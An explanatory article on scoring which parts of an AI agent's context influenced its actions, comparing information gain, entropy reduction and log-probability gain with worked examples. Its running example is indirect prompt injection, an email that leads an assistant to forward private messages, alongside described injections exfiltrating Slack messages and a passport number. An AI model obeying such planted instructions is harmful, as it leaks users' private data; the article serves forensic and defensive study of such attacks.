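# Attributing an AI agent's later actions to earlier context by information gain

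## Agents, action distributions and information gain

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. Software carries out actions that the model specifies, such as running commands, searching files or sending messages, and returns the results as text. Before the agent takes an action that matters, the model may have received a system prompt, several user requests, dozens of tool outputs and a long record of its own earlier steps. Context attribution is the attempt to identify which parts of that text contributed to the model's output.

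Statisticians use expected information gain to decide which experiment would teach them most about something unknown. In principle, the same quantity can score each piece of an agent's context, with the agent's next action as the unknown and the content of the piece as the experimental result.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the cycle runs in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The surrounding program, or harness, assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model receives the prompt as tokens (integers that stand for entries in its vocabulary) and generates new tokens one at a time. Its output is either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a directory. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle stops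 when the model returns a message instead, and a single user request can take hundreds of tool calls.

Each new prompt begins with the whole of the previous one, so an instruction from the first step is normally still in the context at the hundredth. Long runs are an exception because every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens per query. When a conversation passes a set threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, including an encrypted item that preserves the model's understanding of the earlier conversation. After this compaction, the original instruction may no longer be in the context, and an investigator cannot read the encrypted item.

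The usual notation treats the agent as a policy, p(a | context), which gives the probability of each action a in a given context. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, write the context at step t as a history: the user's task plus all earlier actions and observations. The agent samples an action from the policy given that history. The action consists of tool calls, each with its arguments, and sometimes some accompanying text. Executing the calls yields observations, which join the history for step t + 1. With a language model the probability of an action is a product over its tokens:

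p(a | context) = p(token 1 | context) × p(token 2 | context, token 1) × …

The action distribution is the set of these probabilities for everything the agent might do next. A log of the run records only the action the agent took, which is a single draw from this distribution. If an agent deleted a file, a reader cannot tell from the log whether the deletion was nearly certain or unlikely.

A context unit is a piece of context that the investigator scores as a whole. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, sort an agent's history into user input, thoughts, tool calls, observations and memories, and then divide the most influential of these components into sentences. Codex prompts contain a few more kinds of item. Between them the two sources give roughly this list:

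- instructions from the developer or operator, including the system prompt and any rules about permissions
- definitions of the available tools
- messages from the user
- descriptions of the environment, such as the current working directory
- the agent's own earlier reasoning and tool calls
- tool outputs, among them retrieved documents and error messages
- memories that the agent stored in earlier sessions
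- summaries left by compaction

Codex also assigns each item in its initial prompt one of four roles, which are system, developer, user and assistant in decreasing order of priority. The role indicates how much weight the item should carry, whereas attribution concerns the item's actual influence on the agent's actions.

### The attribution question

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarize the day's unread messages and draft replies. The assistant does so, but also forwards a private message to an outside address. An investigator with the complete log finds three possible causes. The system prompt may contain a line about keeping partners informed. The user's request may have been loose enough to cover forwarding. Or one of the retrieved emails may have contained an instruction that the model followed, an attack that security researchers call indirect prompt injection. He et al.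 describe such an attack on an email assistant, in which a message contains a hidden instruction to send the user's passport number to a stranger.

Reading the log may not show which part of the context led to the action. Another injected text that He and colleagues print describes a protocol for new employees, under which someone must collect the messages from all Slack channels and send them to a website for an audit. It contains no telltale phrase about ignoring previous instructions, and the same words could appear in a legitimate system prompt. Asking the agent for its reasons is no more reliable, since a compromised model can generate a plausible justification after the fact. The investigator needs to measure how far the action distribution moves when one unit of the context is varied and the rest is kept fixed.

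This differs from finding the step at which an agent went wrong, because a unit can influence an action without being mistaken, and many mistakes in a long log influence nothing. Failure attribution, as Qian and colleagues call that task, starts from an explicit failure, such as a booking that never went through, and works back to the faulty step. In their counterexample, a customer-service agent receives a question about a delayed shipment and immediately issues a refund, driven by a stored memory of high ratings for earlier refunds. Nothing has failed and the customer may well be delighted, so there is no error to trace.

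Context attribution is also distinct from training-data attribution. Training determines the policy p, whereas context attribution takes p as given and varies its input. The effects of context and training are hard to separate in practice, because the same fact may be in both the context and the model's weights. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this with 1,987 cybersecurity questions. They paired each question with equal numbers of passages from a corpus used to fine-tune the model and a corpus held out of fine-tuning. Scores from four existing attribution methods could not be used to tell the two sources apart.

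Trinh and colleagues use an example to show why attribution differs from checking whether a document supports a statement. A passage correctly states that the command df.append() works in version 1 of pandas, a Python library for data analysis, and so supports the model's answer. But if the model already knows this, deleting the passage changes nothing and the passage's score is close to zero. Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure of the attribution method. It is a failure for someone verifying citations, but not for the investigator of the forwarded email, because the passage did not influence the model.

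 A low score still leaves one thing open, namely whether the unit was irrelevant or merely repeated what the weights already contained.

### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

Measuring how far an action distribution moves takes three quantities from information theory, and coins are enough to illustrate all of them.

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is:

H(A) = Σ p(a) log₂ [1 / p(a)]

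The sum runs over all possible outcomes a. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 75% of the time has 0.81 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0 bits. *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* (Timme and Lapish, 2018) suggests thinking of bits as the average number of yes/no questions needed to determine the outcome. Natural logarithms give the same quantity in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). An agent's action distribution has low entropy when one action is almost certain and high entropy when many are about equally likely.

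KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution p lies from another distribution q:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log₂ [p(a) / q(a)]

Suppose someone believes a coin is fair and then learns that it lands heads 75% of the time. The divergence of the new distribution from the old one is 0.19 bits. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.21 bits, so the measure is not symmetric and the order has to be stated. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions are identical. It can be positive even when entropy stays the same. If a coin goes from 90% heads to 90% tails, the outcome is as uncertain as before, but the divergence is about 2.5 bits.

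Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average:

I(X; A) = H(A) − H(A | X) = Σ p(x, a) log₂ [p(x, a) / (p(x) p(a))]

Here H(A | X) is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about A that remains once X is known, averaged over the values of X. Timme and Lapish's tutorial uses the example of two fair coins that match 80% of the time. The second coin has an entropy of 1 bit before the first is seen and 0.72 bits afterwards (the tutorial prints 0.73, apparently a rounding slip), so the mutual information is 0.28 bits. Each coin carries the same amount of information about the other, so mutual information alone cannot show which influences which. With an agent, the investigator establishes the direction of influence by changing the context and recomputing the action probabilities.

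### Expected information gain

Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, trace the criterion to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. An experimenter has to choose an experiment before seeing its result. Lindley's proposal was to value each candidate by the average reduction in uncertainty that its outcome would bring. If Θ is the unknown quantity and X the outcome, then

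EIG = Σ p(x) [H(Θ) − H(Θ | X = x)]

The entropy H(Θ) does not depend on x, so averaging over x leaves it unchanged. The average of H(Θ | X = x) is, by definition, the conditional entropy H(Θ | X). The expected information gain is therefore H(Θ) − H(Θ | X), which is the mutual information between the outcome X and the unknown Θ.

A second route leads to the same place. Take the KL divergence from the distribution before the experiment to the distribution after it, and average over outcomes:

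Σ p(x) Σ p(θ | x) log₂ [p(θ | x) / p(θ)]

Since p(x) p(θ | x) is the joint probability p(x, θ), this is the second formula for mutual information, rearranged. The equality holds only if p(θ) is the average of the distributions p(θ | x). Any other baseline makes the average divergence larger than the mutual information.

The two routes agree only on average. For a single outcome, as Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, point out, the entropy difference can be negative while the KL divergence cannot. Imagine a box with six two-headed coins and four ordinary ones. Someone draws a coin and flips it. Before anyone inspects the coin, the chance of heads is 80% and the entropy of the flip is 0.72 bits. Inspecting it has these effects:

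| Coin drawn | Probability | Chance of heads | Entropy reduction (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-headed | 0.6 | 100% | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Ordinary | 0.4 | 50% | −0.28 | 0.32 |
| Average | | 80% | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Finding an ordinary coin makes the flip harder to predict, hence the negative entry. (That the two divergences coincide is an accident of the numbers.)

Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) note in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* that the unknown can be almost anything, not just a physical constant. It can even be a model's future predictions, as long as the unknown and the outcome can be simulated together. The choice of unknown affects which experiment is best. In one example from Huan and colleagues, a substance drifts and spreads from a source, and the experimenter has one sensor to place. The best location for finding the source is markedly different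 from the best location for predicting the concentration at a particular point later.

For an agent, the unknown is the action A and the outcome is the content X of one context unit. The investigator holds the rest of the context fixed and chooses a replacement distribution, which assigns a probability to each alternative content for the unit. The baseline is the probability-weighted average of the agent's action distributions under these alternatives. The realized information gain is the KL divergence from that baseline to the action distribution under the unit's actual content. The expected information gain is the probability-weighted average of the same divergence, computed for each alternative in place of the actual content.

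The analogy is imperfect because an experimenter calculates expected gain before anyone has seen the outcome, while an investigator already has the email. To calculate it, the investigator needs other emails that could have arrived, which the log does not contain. Expected gain also describes the effect of receiving some email at that point in the context more than the effect of the particular email that arrived.

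On the other hand, the averaged baseline guarantees that expected gain is never negative, however badly the model updates. There is no such guarantee when the two distributions are an agent's beliefs before and after a retrieval. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) uses those distributions and defines gain as a reduction in uncertainty about an answer. Its proof that expected gain is never negative assumes consistent Bayesian updating, which language models do not reliably perform. The paper gives this as the reason why a misleading document can produce a negative realized gain, but the box of coins example shows that a perfectly consistent reasoner can also end up less certain.

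Most work that applies information gain to language-model agents uses it to evaluate options in advance, as Lindley did. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a benchmark for detecting legal hallucinations, includes a prompt that tells an agent to choose the action from which it should learn the most about the facts of its task. The action there serves as an experiment, whereas attribution tries to explain an action already taken. *Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents* (2026) is closer to attribution. It computes the information gain of a context for a given query, notes that the average over contexts is mutual information, and finds higher values for relevant lessons from past experience than for random context. This is evidence about which material is useful to supply, but it does not identify which unit in a finished run influenced the agent's action. As of December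 2026, no published study appears to have tested the full expected-information-gain criterion on agent trajectories.

The established alternatives are ablation and gradient attribution. Ablation removes or replaces context units and measures how the model's output probabilities change. Gradient attribution scores each input by the derivative of an output score with respect to the input's numerical representation.

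## Choosing which information quantity to compute

An investigator with an agent's log knows what the context unit contained and which action the agent took. Expected information gain averages over the possible contents and actions. Realized information gain and entropy reduction use the actual content but still average over actions, while log-probability gain uses both the actual content and the actual action. These quantities can differ for the same unit, even in sign.

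### From experiments to context units

Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, describe an experiment by its design, its outcome and the quantity it should reveal. In their setting the design is an unlabelled input for which someone could buy a label, and the outcome is the label. Attribution fits the same scheme:

| Experimental design | Attribution |
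|---|---|
| Unknown quantity | The agent's later action |
| Experiment | Reading one context unit |
| Outcome | The unit's content |
| Distribution before the experiment | Action distribution averaged over the replacement distribution |
| Distribution after the experiment | Action distribution given the unit's content |

Information gain about an agent's next action differs from information gain in an experiment mainly in what is unknown. An isotope's half-life is fixed before anyone measures it, and enough measurements will determine it precisely, but an agent's next action has no value until the software samples it. The uncertainty comes from the policy's own randomness, so it would remain even for an investigator who knew the entire context and every weight in the model. A bit of information gain therefore measures a change in what the agent is likely to do, not the discovery of a hidden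 fact.

The steps also run in the opposite order. An experimenter starts with a prior and derives the posterior with Bayes' rule, which is often the hard part. An investigator studying an agent gets the "posterior" directly, by running the model with the unit's content in place, and then averages over alternative contents to get the "prior".

Bickford Smith and colleagues mainly considered which unknown the information should be about. In active learning, where a program selects the examples to label for training, most earlier work had sought information about a model's parameters. They show that such information can be useless for prediction. In one example, a model learns a function from noisy observations, but predictions are needed only for inputs between 0 and 1. As the observations grow in number and move further from that range, the information they give about the whole function grows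 without limit, while the information they give about the needed predictions shrinks to zero. In an experiment, parameter-based selection became less accurate as the pool of candidates grew, because larger pools contain more obscure inputs, which the criterion favours.

Their alternative is the expected predictive information gain (EPIG). It is the mutual information between a candidate's label y and the label y* of a target input x*, averaged over the inputs on which people will use the model:

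EPIG(x) = average over x* of I(y; y* | x, x*)

Attribution similarly scores an action and ignores the context's other effects on the model. A retrieved news article may change the model's answers to hundreds of questions without changing the probability that it forwards a message. But EPIG doesn't quite measure what an investigator needs. In EPIG, one label is informative about another only because both depend on uncertain parameters, whereas an agent's parameters are fixed. EPIG also averages over many targets, while an investigator usually wants to explain one decision.

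*When, Where, How* (Frey, 2026) comes closer. Frey works with tabular foundation models, which take labelled table rows as context and predict the labels of other rows without retraining. To measure what a row's label would contribute, Frey appends the row to the context once with each possible label and records the predictions for the target rows each time. The score is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average of the separate entropies. This is the expected information gain of a context unit, with the model's own label probabilities as the replacement distribution.

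The criterion beat the best previous selection rule on 15 of 20 benchmarks, although a simple nearest-neighbour rule did about as well with an eighth of the computation. These results are about choosing which labels to acquire, not identifying which rows explain a prediction. The method would also be harder to apply to an agent. Frey's tables had between two and seven classes, so the model could be run on every alternative, but it isn't possible to list every email an agent could write.

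### A worked example

Suppose the email assistant can summarize a message after reading it, forward it, or ask the user what to do. One message in ten contains an instruction to forward, and the rest are ordinary. The action probabilities below are invented.

| Email | Probability | Summarize | Forward | Ask | Realized gain (bits) | Entropy reduction (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.065 | 0.285 |
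| Instructing | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 1.82 | −0.165 |
| Average | | 0.83 | 0.093 | 0.077 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The realized gain of the instructing email is the sum of three terms, one per action:

0.20 × log₂(0.20 / 0.83) + 0.75 × log₂(0.75 / 0.093) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05 / 0.077) = −0.41 + 2.26 − 0.03 = 1.82 bits

Nearly all of it comes from forwarding. An ordinary email has a gain of only 0.065 bits, because the agent's average behavior is already close to its behavior on ordinary email. Weighting the ordinary email's gain by 0.9 and the other gain by 0.1 gives an expected information gain of 0.24 bits.

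Entropy reduction also averages 0.24 bits, but it ranks the two emails in the opposite order. The action has an entropy of 0.83 bits before the content is known. The instructing email raises it to 0.99 bits, because an agent that forwards three times in four is less predictable than one that nearly always summarizes. The email that changed the agent's behavior most therefore scores −0.165 bits, and an investigator who sorted context units by entropy reduction would put it at the bottom of the list.

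Neither measure uses the action that the agent took. Log-probability gain does:

log₂ [p(action | content) / p(action)]

If the agent forwarded the message, the instructing email scores log₂(0.75 / 0.093) = 3.01 bits. The score is −0.62 bits if the agent asked the user instead and −2.05 bits if it summarized, because the email made both actions less likely. Averaging the three scores over the agent's probabilities after reading the email again gives the realized gain of 1.82 bits. The 3.01 bits also measure how strongly forwarding indicates that the email contained an instruction. Because the instruction made forwarding about eight times as likely, a forwarded message makes an instruction about eight times as likely, raising its probability from 10% to 81%.

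The choice depends on what the investigator wants to know. Log-probability gain applies to one action in one run, such as forwarding the private message. Realized gain also applies to one run, but it covers every action the agent might have taken. That can matter if the agent happened to ask the user and the investigator wants to know how close it came to forwarding the message. Expected gain applies to a channel, here incoming email, over many runs. A designer could use it to decide which inputs most need protection.

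Expected gain is a poor guide to rare attacks, however. Suppose that only one email in a thousand contains the instruction and everything else stays the same. The realized gain of the instructing email rises from 1.82 to 3.42 bits, because the average action distribution is now almost identical to the one for ordinary emails. The expected gain falls from 0.24 to 0.0034 bits. Now suppose that half of all runs include a second unit, a line in the user's request telling the agent to check before acting, and that this line changes the probabilities from (0.90, 0.02, 0.08) to (0.50, 0.02, 0.48). Its expected gain is 0.16 bits, more than 45 times that of the email channel, although it does not make forwarding any more likely.

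Mutual information is symmetric, so the expected gain also equals the average information that the action provides about which content the unit had. *Measuring and Analyzing Intelligence via Contextual Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) makes this point for contexts and next tokens. The expected gain therefore cannot exceed the entropy of the content, whatever the action probabilities are. When one email in a thousand differs from the rest, that entropy is 0.011 bits. The email channel could not score above this limit even if the rare email caused a catastrophe every time, so an investigator who cares about harm has to weight the outcomes separately.

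The sampling settings also affect the scores. If the temperature (the parameter that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before sampling) is zero, the agent always takes its most probable action. In the original example, it would summarize every ordinary email and forward every instructing one. The realized gain of the instructing email would then be 3.32 bits instead of 1.82, even though the model and the message are the same.

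### Persuasion and susceptibility scores

*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) is the closest precedent. It puts a sentence in front of a factual question and measures how the model's answer distribution changes. The sentence's persuasion score is the KL divergence from the average answer distribution to the distribution with that sentence in place, which is its realized information gain. Averaging these scores over sentences gives the question's susceptibility score, which is the expected information gain.

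The susceptibility formula compares the model's answer probabilities given a context with their average over contexts. This baseline is easy to misread, because *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (2024), a follow-up that looks for a calculation requiring less computation, describes susceptibility intuitively as the average difference between answers before and after the model receives a context. Deleting the context is another possible baseline and generally gives different scores.

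Du and colleagues took 122 relations, such as *capital* and *alumniOf*, from the YAGO knowledge graph. For each relation, they collected 50 real entities, used GPT-4 to generate 50 fake ones, and created 600 contexts from templates. A third of the contexts were plain statements, a third added a word such as "definitely", and a third were negations. Each relation had two open questions and two yes–no questions. They tested six models from the open Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

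To validate the persuasion score, Du and colleagues checked whether contexts that changed the model's answer to the one they supported scored higher than contexts that left its answer unchanged. With the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the difference was statistically significant for 59% of the open queries but only 34% of the yes–no queries. The second figure surprised them, and they suspect that the model is biased towards particular words in yes–no questions. The correct answer was always yes, and some contexts may only have raised the probability the model gave to it. That would increase the KL divergence even though the answer stayed the same.

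The validation is mixed, but some mismatch is expected because a distribution can move a long way without its most likely answer changing. Other results were more consistent. Contexts that mentioned the queried entity were significantly more persuasive than contexts that did not for 95–100% of open queries and 83–100% of yes–no queries, depending on the model. Real entities were significantly less susceptible than fake ones for 73 of 122 open queries and 61 of 122 yes–no queries, which fits the point that a context has less effect when the weights already supply the answer. Negated statements differed from plain ones for most queries, but in no consistent direction.

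Computing a distribution over every possible answer takes too much compute, so Du and colleagues used only the distribution over the next token in their experiments. They acknowledge that this signal is noisy when the context and the model's prior knowledge suggest answers that begin with the same token. The problem would be much worse for agents. Two tool calls that forward a message, one to a colleague and one to a stranger, may be identical until the address, so a score for the first token could be zero for the email that supplied the stranger's address.

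The contexts were also artificial. Du and colleagues gave each of the 600 the same probability and note that the scores depend on this sample. None of the questions involved tools or a sequence of actions, so the study supports the two quantities as measures of influence on short answers but does not show how they would perform on an agent's log.

### Adding up the scores of several units

A log contains many units, and it would be convenient if their scores added up to a total. Suppose an agent reads content x₁ and then content x₂. Entropy reductions add up by construction, because the middle terms cancel:

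H(A) − H(A | x₁, x₂) = [H(A) − H(A | x₁)] + [H(A | x₁) − H(A | x₁, x₂)]

Realized gains generally do not:

D(p(a | x₁, x₂) ‖ p(a)) ≠ D(p(a | x₁) ‖ p(a)) + D(p(a | x₁, x₂) ‖ p(a | x₁))

Kirsch and Gal (2021) prove both statements in *A Practical & Unified Notation for Information-Theoretic Quantities in ML*. The inequality arises because the two sides weight the effect of x₁ differently. The right side uses the action probabilities after x₁ alone as weights, but an exact split of the total would need the probabilities after both.

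In the email example, the instructing email moves the action distribution from (0.83, 0.093, 0.077) to (0.20, 0.75, 0.05), a realized gain of 1.82 bits. If a security notice then moves the distribution back, the realized gain of that step is 1.47 bits. The two gains sum to 3.29 bits, but the joint realized gain is zero because the distribution is back where it started. The other two quantities do sum to zero. Entropy reduction is −0.165 bits for the email and +0.165 for the notice, and the log-probability gain for forwarding is +3.01 bits and then −3.01. For an investigator, the mismatch in realized gain is not always a defect, since both the attack and the notice had large effects that a total of zero would hide.

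Neuroscientists faced the same problem when measuring how much a single neural response reveals about a stimulus. They call the KL divergence specific surprise and the entropy difference specific information. Kirsch and Gal reserve "information gain" for the entropy difference, so it helps to check the formula when a paper uses that term. Deweese and Meister (1999), in *How to measure the information gained from one symbol*, considered it a serious flaw that specific surprise is not additive over successive observations. They recommended specific information and proved that it is the only additive definition.

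Thirty years earlier, Blachman (1968), in *The amount of information that y gives about X*, had reached the opposite preference from much the same mathematics. Blachman showed that no measure for a single outcome has all the desirable properties of mutual information. Requiring additivity leads to the entropy difference, while requiring either non-negativity or independence from the coordinates that describe the variable leads to the KL divergence. Blachman considered the KL form more useful. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010), which divides information among several sources, also uses the KL form and cites the proof that it is the only one that is never negative.

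An example in *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus* (Bezzi, 2018) suggests which measure suits attribution. Place cells in the hippocampus fire when an animal is in a particular location. Bezzi models a rat running along a track with six positions and a cell that is silent in five of them and fires at about 20 hertz, with some variation, in the sixth. The sixth position is by far the most informative when measured by specific surprise, in line with the usual view that the cell encodes that place. It is the least informative when measured by specific information, because silence is perfectly predictable and the firing rate is not. The instructing email resembles the sixth position because the response it produces is both unusual and variable. Bezzi concludes only that the two measures suit different questions. Realized gain better matches the question of which unit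 influenced the agent, but its scores cannot be summed over units.

All of these quantities can also be summed over the parts of an action, such as the choice of a tool and then its arguments. The realized gain for the whole action equals the gain for the tool plus the average gain for the arguments given the tool, where the average is over the tools that the agent might choose with the actual content in place. The same rule applies token by token. *SuffiCE* (2026), a paper on compaction, extends it to an agent's entire later trajectory, comparing how the agent continues with its full context and with a shortened one. Adding up a term for each later step, along trajectories generated from the full context, gives an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence between the two trajectory distributions, provided that no further compaction or truncation occurs along the way. Because *SuffiCE* compares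 two versions of a context and uses no replacement distribution, it does not test expected information gain.

| Quantity | Can be negative | Adds up over units read in sequence | Adds up over parts of an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | No | Yes | Yes |
| Realized information gain | No | No | Yes |
| Entropy reduction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Log-probability gain | Yes | Yes | Yes |

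Even when scores add up over units, each unit's score depends on the units before it. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* gives the example of a question about where the band behind the album *Love Bites* formed. One document identifies the band as Buzzcocks, and another says Buzzcocks formed in Bolton. Providing both documents yielded a larger gain than the sum of the gains from providing each alone. The second document produces a larger gain when the model already has the first, so the order in which an investigator adds the units determines which of them gets the credit.

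### Entropy-based gain in recent work on agents

The information gain in *Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents* is an entropy reduction, computed over everything that the agent generates in response to a query. The purpose is efficiency. If each output token carries at least h bits of uncertainty on average, then

expected output length ≤ (entropy without the context − gain) / h

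A context with a larger gain therefore lowers the upper limit on how long the agent will work. In the experiments, output length rose with the estimated entropy. Entropy reduction is a sensible choice here because a designer who wants short runs has reason to prefer a predictable agent.

The paper also interprets a gain of zero or less as a sign that the context may be misleading or noisy. The email example shows why an investigator should not rely on this. The instructing email has an entropy reduction of −0.165 bits, so it would look suspicious. But suppose the attacker writes a better one, which makes the agent forward the message 98% of the time and take each of the other actions 1% of the time. The entropy reduction becomes +0.72 bits because the agent is now highly predictable, so the more dangerous email would count as an effective context. The realized gain correctly rises, from 1.82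 to 2.9 bits.

*Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* runs into the same difficulty with retrieved documents. To estimate how certain a model is, the method samples several answers with and without the retrieved evidence and groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein" count as one. It then compares the entropy over the groups. The paper welcomes the negative gains from misleading documents as a penalty that teaches the agent to avoid such retrievals. A document that makes the model confident in a wrong answer would earn a reward, however. For this reason the reward used in training is a log-probability gain for the correct answer:

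reward = log p(correct answer | evidence) − log p(correct answer | no evidence)

A 3-billion-parameter model averaged 34.6% accuracy over seven question-answering benchmarks with this term at its best weight, compared with 29.9% without it. The improvement supports the log-probability reward but provides little evidence about the entropy version that motivated it.

Realized gain measures the size of a shift but not its direction. *Entropic Context Shaping* (2026) gives the example of a model asked where the 2021 Super Bowl took place. A passage that correctly names Tampa and a false one that names Glendale both produce a large KL divergence. Other unsigned measures, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence that some ablation methods use, have the same limitation. In *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) instead use the Wasserstein distance to measure movement towards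 a chosen target distribution.

Both remedies need a target. In question answering, the target is the correct answer, but an agent deciding what to do with an email may have several acceptable actions and no answer key. The investigator can instead use the action under investigation as the target. For the forwarded message, the log-probability gain for forwarding is 3.01 bits for the instructing email and −2.2 bits for an ordinary one, so only the instructing email made forwarding more likely. The two realized gains don't show this difference because both are positive.

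## Choosing the context units and what replaces them

The email example treated one message as a single unit with two possible contents. With a real log, the investigator has to decide where each unit begins and ends, what the agent would have received instead of each unit, and how to divide credit between units that overlap. Any of these decisions can change which unit ranks highest.

### Unit size

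In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) score the parts of a context by removing random subsets of them. A part can be a document, paragraph, sentence or word, and they note that the choice depends on the application. An investigator deciding whether to keep trusting a data source needs a score for the whole source, while one looking for an injected instruction needs a score for each sentence.

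Scores for small units do not add up to scores for large ones. Suppose the instructing email has one sentence that tells the agent to forward the message and another that supplies the address. If neither has much effect alone, removing either one undoes nearly all of the email's influence. Each sentence then scores about as much as the whole email did, and the ranking has two items at the top instead of one. Merging units can instead cancel large scores. The instructing email and the security notice that reversed it both had large realized gains, but they would score zero as a single unit.

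An investigator can also score individual sentences and then combine the scores. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces an agent's statements back through a conversation and gives each turn the score of its highest-scoring sentence. Adding the sentence scores instead would favor long turns. For example, a tool output with 40 sentences worth 0.1 bits each would total 4 bits and outrank an email with a single sentence worth 2 bits, whereas taking the maximum ranks the email first.

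Tang and colleagues also compared sentences with single words as units, using 122 statements from 20 conversations. They scored each method from 0 to 1 on how well it recovered the annotated links between turns. A method that averages the model's attention weights (internal numbers that control how much each token draws on earlier ones) scored 0.16 higher with sentences on one benchmark and 0.13 higher on the other. Attention tends to concentrate on punctuation and common words, and longer units reduce the effect of this. AttnTrace, which applies attention to random samples of the context, did better with words but ran much more slowly. The samples are small and neither method computes information gain, but the results suggest no unit size is best for every scoring method.

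Smaller units also mean more scores to estimate. The median conversation in one of the benchmarks has 77 sentences, and Tang and colleagues ran ContextCite with only 64 ablations per attribution. ContextCite can still produce scores because it assumes that few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found this assumption reasonable for summaries and question answering, where only a few sentences changed the probability of a response by a factor of two or more.

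*Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) examines a related problem with the citations that models write themselves, which may not match what influenced the models. The paper concludes that a benchmark with one fixed unit size can rank models in the wrong order. It would be sensible to score an agent's log at two unit sizes and check whether the same material ranks highest in both.

### Deletion and replacement

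The simplest way to score a unit is to delete it, as ContextCite does. Suppose that with no email in its context, the assistant summarizes with probability 0.30, forwards with probability 0.01 and asks the user with probability 0.69. It mostly asks because it has nothing to summarize. The realized gains are then very different from those under the replacement average:

| Email | Probability | Gain over deletion (bits) | Gain over replacement average (bits) |
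|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 1.20 | 0.065 |
| Instructing | 0.1 | 4.37 | 1.82 |
| Average | | 1.51 | 0.24 |

The ordinary email's score is about 18 times higher under deletion. Nearly all of that score comes from an email having arrived at all, which is rarely what an investigator wants to know about a forwarded message. In a ranking based on deletion, an ordinary email could easily rank above a line in the system prompt that actually encouraged forwarding.

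As noted earlier, realized gains average to mutual information only when the baseline is the replacement average. A short calculation gives the excess under any other baseline. For any baseline q(a), the logarithm of p(a | x) / q(a) is the sum of the logarithms of p(a | x) / p(a) and p(a) / q(a), where p(a) is the replacement average. Averaging over actions and contents gives

Σ p(x) D(p(a | x) ‖ q(a)) = I(X; A) + D(p(a) ‖ q(a))

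The last term is the excess, which with deletion is 1.27 bits, the difference between 1.51 and 0.24. The investigator also has to average the probabilities before taking logarithms. Averaging the log-probabilities of forwarding instead would raise the instructing email's log-probability gain from 3.01 to 4.71 bits.

Deletion can also create contexts that the agent would never meet. In an example from *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), removing "is" from "This movie is great" leaves the ungrammatical "This movie great". In an agent's log, deletion can leave a tool call with no output or a reply to a message that no longer exists. The model may then be reacting to the gap. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) tested text classifiers and found that those trained on inputs with missing parts handled such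 inputs much better than standard models did. It recommends this training for anyone who plans to explain a model by removing parts of its input. This doesn't help much with an agent that has already acted, because retraining would change the policy under investigation.

Neutral filler, such as the line "content removed", at least preserves the structure of the conversation. But the agent may never have seen that line either, and it might ask the user what happened to the email. Filler is also a single fixed baseline, so the extra term in the equation remains.

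### Where the alternative contents come from

Replacements should be contents that could plausibly have appeared in the same place, and one source is the logs of other runs. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that dropping an input is an intervention, so its replacement should be drawn from the input's overall distribution, regardless of the other inputs' values. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) supports this with a model of loan defaults. Changing the inputs ranked highest by this approach reduced the predicted risk of default far more than changing the inputs ranked highest when replacements depended on the other inputs.

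The disadvantage of replacing an email with one from someone else's inbox is that the new email may mention people and projects that appear nowhere else in the context. The investigator could instead choose replacements that fit the rest of the conversation. If only one unit varies, this cannot give credit to an input that the model ignores, because changing that input has no effect. But if several units are missing at once, the remaining units help determine what replaces them, and can receive credit for the replacements' effects even if the model ignores the remaining units themselves.

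But a replacement that fits too well can hide real influence. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) studied a method that uses a language model to replace one word at a time in a text classifier's input. A highly predictable word always scored close to zero, however important it was to the classifier, because the language model tended to put the same word back. Across six metrics and three datasets, they found no evidence that the method was better than leave-one-out. The same could happen with an agent's log. If a model writes an alternative email after reading the agent's later note that "the email asks me to forward this", the new email will probably contain the same instruction. Showing the model only the context that preceded the email would avoid this.

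*CausalFlow* (2026) uses model-written replacements for a different purpose. It gives a language model a faulty step and feedback about the failure, asks for several minimal corrections, and counts the step as responsible if any of them leads to success. This is a reasonable way to find a repair, but the corrections are chosen to fix the failure and have no probabilities attached, so they do not form a replacement distribution.

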